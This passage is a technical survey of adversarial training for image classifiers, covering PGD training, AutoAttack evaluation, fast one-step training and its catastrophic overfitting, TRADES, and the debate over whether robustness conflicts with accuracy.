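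The existing theory on how well the search works covers much simpler cases than deep networks. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* proves that, for a two-layer network with a squared-error loss, projected gradient ascent very probably finds a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps. For deep networks, the evidence for PGD is experimental.

### A hundred thousand restarts

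Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

The searches ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the directions to them from the original picture were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface apparently has many separate peaks of similar height, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches.

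From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. They called PGD a universal first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attacker uses gradients but nothing more elaborate. If the conjecture is right, a network trained to resist PGD should resist every other gradient attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to withstand any opponent with realistic computing time, but not one with unlimited time.

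The 100,000 restarts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because every search used the same update rule and loss function. Their agreement doesn't show what a different kind of search would find. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist, and argued only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

Small differences in the height of the loss maxima can also matter. On MNIST, their network kept 91.8% accuracy against one search of 100 steps per picture, and 89.3% when the attacker could make 20 such searches and keep the best. For about one picture in forty, a single search failed but one of the others succeeded. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy by 1.4 points. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while its permitted range is 0.6 wide, so the shorter search could not always get from one end of the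 range to the other.

### Robustness needs larger networks

In adversarial training, every picture within ε of a training picture must get the same label as that picture, so the classifier has to separate boxes rather than the single points it separates in ordinary training. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through the corners of many boxes, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes may have to be much more complicated.

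Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a small network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training but gave every image the same label under PGD training.

A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and no adversary can increase it. If no other setting of a small network's weights has a worst-case loss below 2.3, a constant answer is the best solution to the two-level problem, which would explain the collapse. Training reached lower worst-case losses with larger networks.

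"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider on CIFAR-10. The accuracies below are for the full test set of 10,000 pictures, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
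| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks show label leaking. They are more accurate under their own attack than on clean pictures, and their accuracy against PGD is 0%. Under PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, so in this experiment size mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that came with robustness. That loss was still considerable, as PGD training raised the wide network's clean error from 4.8% to 12.7%. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

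Results on MNIST were much better. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. An ordinarily trained network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM alone.

Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of the robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero if the pixel is too dark. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and an adversary who can brighten a dark pixel by at most 0.3 cannot get it over a high enough threshold. Thresholding does not work this way on colour photographs, which probably explains much of the gap between the two datasets. But thresholds alone were not enough to make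 a network robust. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test picture.

### What "guarantee" can mean

Mądry and colleagues wrote of a path towards "guaranteed" robustness. For a single image, a worst-case loss below ln 2, about 0.69, would guarantee correct classification, because the network would always give the correct label a probability above one half. But PGD gives only the highest loss it finds, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a PGD loss of 0.5 does not rule out misclassification.

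The loss was also not small on CIFAR-10, where the network got 54% of test pictures wrong under attack. The 2017 paper therefore had a guarantee that would follow from a quantity nobody could compute, and a conjecture that PGD comes close to that quantity. The team made the conjecture easy to test by publishing their code and inviting other researchers to attack their networks.

Mądry and colleagues began the MNIST challenge with a network whose weights they kept secret. According to GitHub's *mnist challenge*, the strongest attack while the weights were secret left the network with 92.76% accuracy, and they released the weights in October 2017. Attackers with the weights did a little better over the following years. The leaderboard as copied by Ecosyste.ms lists the best attack, from August 2021, as leaving 88.00% accuracy. This is only 1.3 points below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues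 had measured on another network, trained in the same way from different random weights.

### The tests of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the most influential early test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, all of which were supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

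If a defence put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, such as compressing the picture, they ran that step normally but computed the gradient as if it left the picture unchanged. If a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

PGD training was one of the two defences whose claims held up under attack. The CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, had been reported as far less robust, and it kept about 15% accuracy against perturbations limited to half the size.

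Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a column of mercury marks a temperature. This blocks ordinary gradients, so its designers trained the network against an attack devised for the encoding. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the figure for plain PGD training. Adding the encoding to adversarial training had made the network less robust, because the inner search during training was too weak.

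Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be masking gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or an attacker with an unlimited allowance sometimes fails. They noted that Mądry and colleagues had checked for all of these. The CIFAR-10 results look sound, since FGSM and attacks borrowed from other networks both did less damage than direct PGD.

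### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, so a poor choice can leave the search stuck at a low loss however long it runs. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the allowance. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

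Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the network gives the correct label, which it computes from raw scores for all the labels. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the other two labels score 3 and 1. The correct label's probability is then 87%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein's loss instead divides the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example that is 2 divided by 4, or one half, both before and after the multiplication.

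AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the older loss function and one with the newer. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers can't make their own defences look stronger by tuning it badly. On 49 networks from recent papers, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Several defences that had been reported as better than PGD training turned out to be much worse.

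The networks of Mądry and colleagues lost little:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, allowance 8/255 | MNIST network, allowance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure reported earlier | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| Any of the four | 44.04% | 88.50% |

The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence for the first-order conjecture. Two improved versions of PGD and a differently designed gradient attack gave results within half a point of one another, and only about three points below the earlier figure. On MNIST, the attack without gradients did best, which is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns only attacks that use gradients. But Mądry and colleagues had also expected attackers without gradients to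 do worse than those with them, and on MNIST that was wrong by about two points. The thresholds may be the reason, because a pixel below its threshold has a gradient of zero, which gives PGD no information about the effect of raising the pixel's value further.

Cross-entropy has another flaw as an adversary's objective, even when its gradients are sound. Cevher gives an example with four labels, of which "dog" is correct. One change to the picture gives dog a probability of 49% and cat 51%, so the network is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. Another gives dog 26% and each other label slightly less, so the network is right, but its loss is 1.35. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy will choose the second change and fail to fool the network.

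Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, concluded that the learner and the adversary need different objectives. The learner should keep minimising cross-entropy, while the adversary should look for the wrong label whose score it can raise furthest above the correct label's. This takes a separate search for each wrong label, nine on CIFAR-10. In results that Cevher presented for ten-step searches, networks trained this way and networks trained with ordinary PGD were about equally accurate against Auto-PGD at their best point in training (44.3% and 44.4%). The new method lost less of that accuracy by the end of training, finishing at 44.1% compared with 42.6% for ordinary PGD.

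### Outside the perturbation set

All these tests stayed within the allowance used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the allowance passed 0.3. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on max-norm attacks alone gives only limited robustness under other distance measures. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise claims robustness from adversarial training only for the type of change used in training.

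Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic about MNIST. They reported quite good accuracy even against changes with a Euclidean length of 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from pure black to pure white. However, they measured this accuracy with PGD. Square Attack later showed that PGD overestimates this network's robustness even within the original perturbation limit, so the Euclidean figure deserves less trust than the others.

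### Empirical and certified robustness

Every figure so far is empirical, measured against particular attacks. PGD finds a loss that the adversary can cause, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. The certified training method in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019) instead computes an upper bound and trains the network to reduce it. It follows the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and calculates limits on how far each score could move. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no attack within the permitted set can succeed. However, the computed ranges can be far wider than the real ones, so the method may be unable to prove that a robust network is robust. Among the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, the most robust came from certified training. Its proven accuracy was 93.32%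 and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. For CIFAR-10 with large allowances, they judged in 2020 that certified methods could not yet match the empirical robustness of adversarial training.

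## Cheaper one-step training and why it can fail suddenly

PGD training with seven inner steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues took about four days to train on one graphics processor, and two teams that scaled adversarial training to ImageNet used 53 and 128 processors. In 2019 and 2020, researchers reduced the computation by going back to one gradient step at a time. Their methods often work, but the network can lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a single pass through the data, and the training loss shows no sign of it.

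### One backward pass for both players

A backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together with almost no extra computation, but PGD training computes them in separate passes. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues used both gradients from every pass. Their program updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It also takes a full FGSM step on the pixels and projects the result back into the perturbation set.

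One step per pass through the data would make the changes weak, so the program trains on each batch m times in a row to let them build up. It also divides the number of passes by m to keep the total computation constant. On CIFAR-10 with eight repeats, this "free" training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD training. The network kept 46.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, slightly more than the 45.5% from PGD training, and its clean accuracy was about a point lower. Two repeats gave only 33.4% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues needed four processors and two days to train a network that kept 40% accuracy against PGD.

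### FGSM with a random start

Free training starts each batch with the changes left over from the previous one, even though the pictures are different. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that the leftovers themselves were useful and guessed that any start away from the original picture would do. They shifted each pixel value by a random amount within the allowance, took one FGSM step from there, and cut the total change back to the allowance. This needs one backward pass for the pixels and another for the weights, so each pass through the data takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

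They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an allowance of 8 brightness levels, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
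| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but Wong and colleagues' own PGD run did 4.6 points better than their best one-step run.

One-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training less than three times faster. On ImageNet, with an allowance of 2 levels, one-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52, for almost the same robust accuracy (43.4% and 43.3%).

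### The collapse

The networks that scored 0% first became fairly robust during training, then lost all of that robustness very quickly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one FGSM-trained network as this happened. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

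*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss surface bends as this happens. The invented numbers below show the loss for one picture as an attacker moves the picture along the FGSM direction. With two possible labels, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer.

| Stage of training | 0 levels | 2 levels | 4 levels | 6 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
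| Just before the collapse | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| After the collapse | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In the healthy network, the loss rises almost in a straight line, so the full step of 8 levels reaches the worst point. Just before the collapse, a bump forms closer to the original picture, but it is still too low to cause an error. After the collapse, the bump is high enough to cause errors, and FGSM jumps over it to a point where the loss is lower than on the original picture. PGD takes small steps and stays on the bump. This is gradient masking again. Training measures the loss only after the full step of 8 levels, so it does nothing to flatten the bump.

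Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a real network that had collapsed while training with 8-level steps. Its accuracy fell sharply under FGSM steps of 2 levels but stayed high under steps of 6.

### Keeping the loss straight

FGSM assumes that the loss is linear near each picture. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close this is to true by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a randomly altered copy. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Its average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as the FGSM-trained network collapsed. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the cosine falls, but the method is slow because the penalty contains gradients that the program must differentiate again.

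They also disputed why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposed the network to more varied changes. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD training to move every pixel by the full allowance, as FGSM does, robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without that restriction. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the changes smaller. For a step of size α, the average squared change to a pixel is

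$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the mean squared change is 50.5, so the typical change is about 7.1 levels instead of 8. The loss is closer to a straight line over this shorter distance. With α = 16, the typical change is 8 levels again, which fits the 0% in Wong and colleagues' table.

If this is right, FGSM with a fixed step of 7 levels should do equally well without any randomness. It did, with 45.4% robust accuracy compared with 45.6% for the random start, when both runs stopped before any collapse. However, training with a random start worked only for allowances up to 9 levels and collapsed at 10.

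N-FGSM, the method in *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds noise that may be larger than the allowance, takes an FGSM step from the noisy picture, and doesn't cut the result back to the allowance. The total change can be larger than in plain FGSM, so noise cannot help only by keeping changes small. *Make Some Noise* treats the noise as data augmentation, whereas *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) credits a similar method's benefit to a loss that is closer to linear.

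SORA adjusts the step instead. Suppose the slope of the loss along the attack direction is 10 at the start and 5 after a move of 4 levels. If it keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero at 8 levels, where the loss peaks. SORA sets the largest step for the next batch this way, then gives each pixel value a random step up to that size. The second slope comes from the backward pass that training needs anyway. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 18.6% against 15.5%.

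You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss. Let z be the network's scores for the clean picture and d the amount by which the attack changes them. Cross-entropy curves only gently as the scores change, so the loss on the attacked picture is at most

$$L(z)+d\cdot\nabla L(z)+\tfrac14\lVert d\rVert^2$$

Training on this upper bound reportedly made several existing one-step methods more robust. But the bound covers only the change that the attack found, so it does not rule out a worse one elsewhere in the perturbation set.

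### Why does training not recover?

The curvature of the loss explains why FGSM misses the worst inputs, but not what the network has learned instead or why it rarely recovers. Researchers have proposed three answers since 2025.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest that the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They recorded how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked pictures, then added up how similar these contributions were between classes. In PGD training, this total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. After catastrophic overfitting, it was 2.1. However, ordinary training also gives low totals, so losing shared features may be a result of losing robustness rather than its cause.

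A second theory likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the collapsed network reads the correct label from a pattern in the FGSM changes, much as in label leaking. They tracked the average FGSM change for each class and added a term to the loss to make the network forget it. With an allowance of 16 levels, training with a random start ended at 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. With the extra term, it ended at 34.0%. (GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at this allowance.)

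This is better evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the supposed cause. But many different penalties prevent the collapse, so we learn little about the mechanism from the success of one. Zhao and colleagues also found that after the collapse, the FGSM changes for different classes overlapped almost completely in their main features. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, and they conclude that the pattern must be weak.

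Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of past weights. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The network lost about three quarters of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so training has almost no gradient to bring the weights back.

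This is the most direct evidence on why recovery is rare, but it doesn't explain why the weights leave. Pan suggests random drift, yet also reports that plain FGSM training pushes the weights steadily in one direction and eventually moves the average too. Random drift therefore cannot fully explain the collapse Pan measured in that kind of training.

The finding led to a remedy in which the program resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out pictures falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it, but four runs are too few to rule out even a high failure rate. The reset also does not work for plain FGSM training.

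### Which methods hold up

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods, using the same type of network, 100 passes through the data, three runs each and no extra training data. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack with an allowance of 8 levels. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The last row comes from Pan, who followed the same protocol.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
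|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 30 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
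| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| Pan's reset method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |

The one-step methods also average their weights, so PGD with weight averaging is the fair comparison. LIET, which removes label information during training, comes within half a point of it on all three datasets and takes about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. FGSM-RS-CS, which adds a penalty to keep the loss from changing suddenly, is the fastest method but scores about two points lower on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM is nearly as robust and needs equally little compute, but it fails on PathMNIST, so results on these datasets may not carry over to others. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the two harder datasets. Pan's method has the best one-step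 results, but Pan chose the strength of its penalties separately for each dataset.

The benchmark's scores understate the effect of collapse. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, usually one from before any collapse, so plain FGSM scores 37% rather than zero.

### Checking during training

Anyone using one-step training can guard against sudden failure by testing the model with PGD during training and stopping when its accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues did this with a small batch of training images, and plain FGSM training ended with 38.9% robust accuracy instead of 0%. Held-out images are a better choice, because robustness on the training images can keep improving after it has begun to fall on new ones. Running ten steps of PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each pass through CIFAR-10 adds only about a tenth to the computation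 of one-step training.

The attack needs enough steps to reveal a collapse, because in Pan's experiment accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse. The program also has to save earlier weights. The collapse took only about 75 batches, a fifth of one pass through the data, so a check after each pass will usually come too late to prevent it.

Even a ten-step PGD test can miss a failure. ELLE, another method in the benchmark, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, and results varied widely between its three runs. The version that passes the check during training therefore still needs a stronger test, such as AutoAttack, before use.

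## Robust image classifiers since 2018, progress and costs

Most researchers have measured progress on the same test, CIFAR-10 with an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best comparable figure is now 74.97%, from a network published in 2025. Better loss functions and training procedures produced the early gains, and most of the later ones came from extra training images, larger networks and more computation.

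The entries below come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers the score. A WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the standard design. Each accuracy is an average over ten classes, some of which are much less robust than others.

| Year | Method | WideResNet | Added training images | Clean | Robust |
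|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | PGD training, stopped early | 34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 34-10 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2020 | Larger network | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Larger network | 70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
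| 2021 | Generated images | 70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generated images | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Size and data chosen by scaling law | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two "larger network" rows come from the same study. Adding real photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8.

### TRADES

A model's error under attack, or robust error, is its clean error plus its boundary error. Boundary error is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly but an adversary can push across its decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) based the training method TRADES on this split in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

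With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, let the sign of a score f(x) be the model's answer. A clean error means that y·f(x) ≤ 0. If the clean answer is right, the adversary needs a permitted picture x′ whose score has the opposite sign, so that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Therefore

$$R_{\text{rob}} = P[\,y f(x)\le 0\,] + P[\,y f(x)>0 \text{ and } f(x)f(x')\le 0 \text{ for some } x'\,]$$

Dropping the condition y·f(x) > 0 can only increase the second probability, so the result is an upper bound on robust error. It also removes the label from the second term, which now measures only whether the model changes its answer. Error counts have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with smooth losses. With more than two labels, the objective becomes

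$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the clean picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on a clean picture of a cat, its clean loss is 0.11. If an attack changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the total loss is about 1.46, most of it from the change in probabilities.

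PGD training teaches the classifier to give the correct label on the attacked picture, while TRADES teaches it to give the correct label on the clean picture and the same answer on the attacked one. TRADES still uses PGD to find the attacked picture, but the search has to start slightly away from the clean picture, because at the clean picture itself the divergence between the two outputs is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

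Increasing β trades clean accuracy for robustness only up to a point. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6.

### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which no classifier can minimize both clean error and robust error. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive segments of length ε. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an adversary who can move the input by ε can always reach a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

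*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a less artificial conflict, between one reliable feature and many weak ones. In its example, the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 900 features is 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

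A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 900 has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse that average, reducing its accuracy to 0.13%. The first feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn 1 into −1.

This problem affects every classifier. Let a be a classifier's error rate when the first feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate when they disagree. Its clean error is δ = 0.95a + 0.05b. Suppose the adversary reverses the 900 weak features of an example with label 1 whose first feature agrees. The result looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 whose first feature disagrees, so the classifier is right about the attacked example only if it would be wrong about the unaltered one. The other cases are symmetric. Its accuracy under attack is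 therefore 0.95b + 0.05a, which is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it learns from.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training pictures slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary test pictures much better than chance. The small alterations must therefore have contained features that help predict the class of ordinary pictures.

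Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real datasets are far apart. Any two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes differ in at least one pixel value by at least about 21% of the brightness range. Changing the pixel values in both pictures by up to 8 levels out of 255 could narrow that difference by only 6.3 percentage points. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on all these pictures must therefore exist, and the researchers blamed training methods for not finding it.

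This answers the striped example, but not the one with 900 weak features. Almost any two examples drawn from that distribution also differ by far more than twice the allowance in some feature, yet the 19δ limit applies to new examples. Separation within a finite sample shows that a network could fit the sample robustly, but not that the same network would be accurate on new pictures.

Another reply is that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from a shortage of data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression problems in which the best model is both accurate and robust. Training on perturbed copies of a small dataset could still increase error on unperturbed inputs, but adding unlabelled data removed the conflict. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*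 (2022) criticises the usual measure of robustness. If the true probability of a label varies between neighbouring pictures, that measure rates a model that reports the probability correctly as less robust than one that gives the same answer for all of them.

The leaderboard results favour the data explanation for the networks built so far. Between 2017 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by 30 percentage points and clean accuracy by 6.5. The two may still conflict closer to the limit of achievable accuracy.

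### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of adversarial training, while robust loss on the training images keeps falling. The PGD runs that Cevher presented show this decline, with a drop of nearly two points late in training. In standard training, large networks can usually fit their training data almost perfectly without losing accuracy on new data.

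Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual, and the attack used in training still finds damaging changes. The network has learned to resist these changes on its training pictures, but that resistance does not carry over to new pictures.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on the kind of held-out test used against catastrophic overfitting. According to Wu and colleagues, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 1,024 held-out pictures and 40 steps of PGD for this test.

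Rice and colleagues found that early stopping made plain PGD training about as robust as TRADES, and that no other standard remedy for overfitting did better by itself. The two scores in the table are close, at 53.42% for PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES, although the PGD network is twice as wide. Training in the published TRADES recipe also ended shortly after a cut in the learning rate. Much of its 9-point lead over the 2017 network may therefore have come from when training stopped rather than from the new loss.

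### A second adversary, for the weights

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) attacks robust overfitting by adding another adversary, which changes the network's weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v\in V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in S}L(w+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

For each batch, the program first uses PGD to find damaging changes to the pictures. It then holds those pictures fixed and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights but applies the update to the original ones. The set V limits the shift in each layer to a small fraction, such as 0.5%, of the size of that layer's weights.

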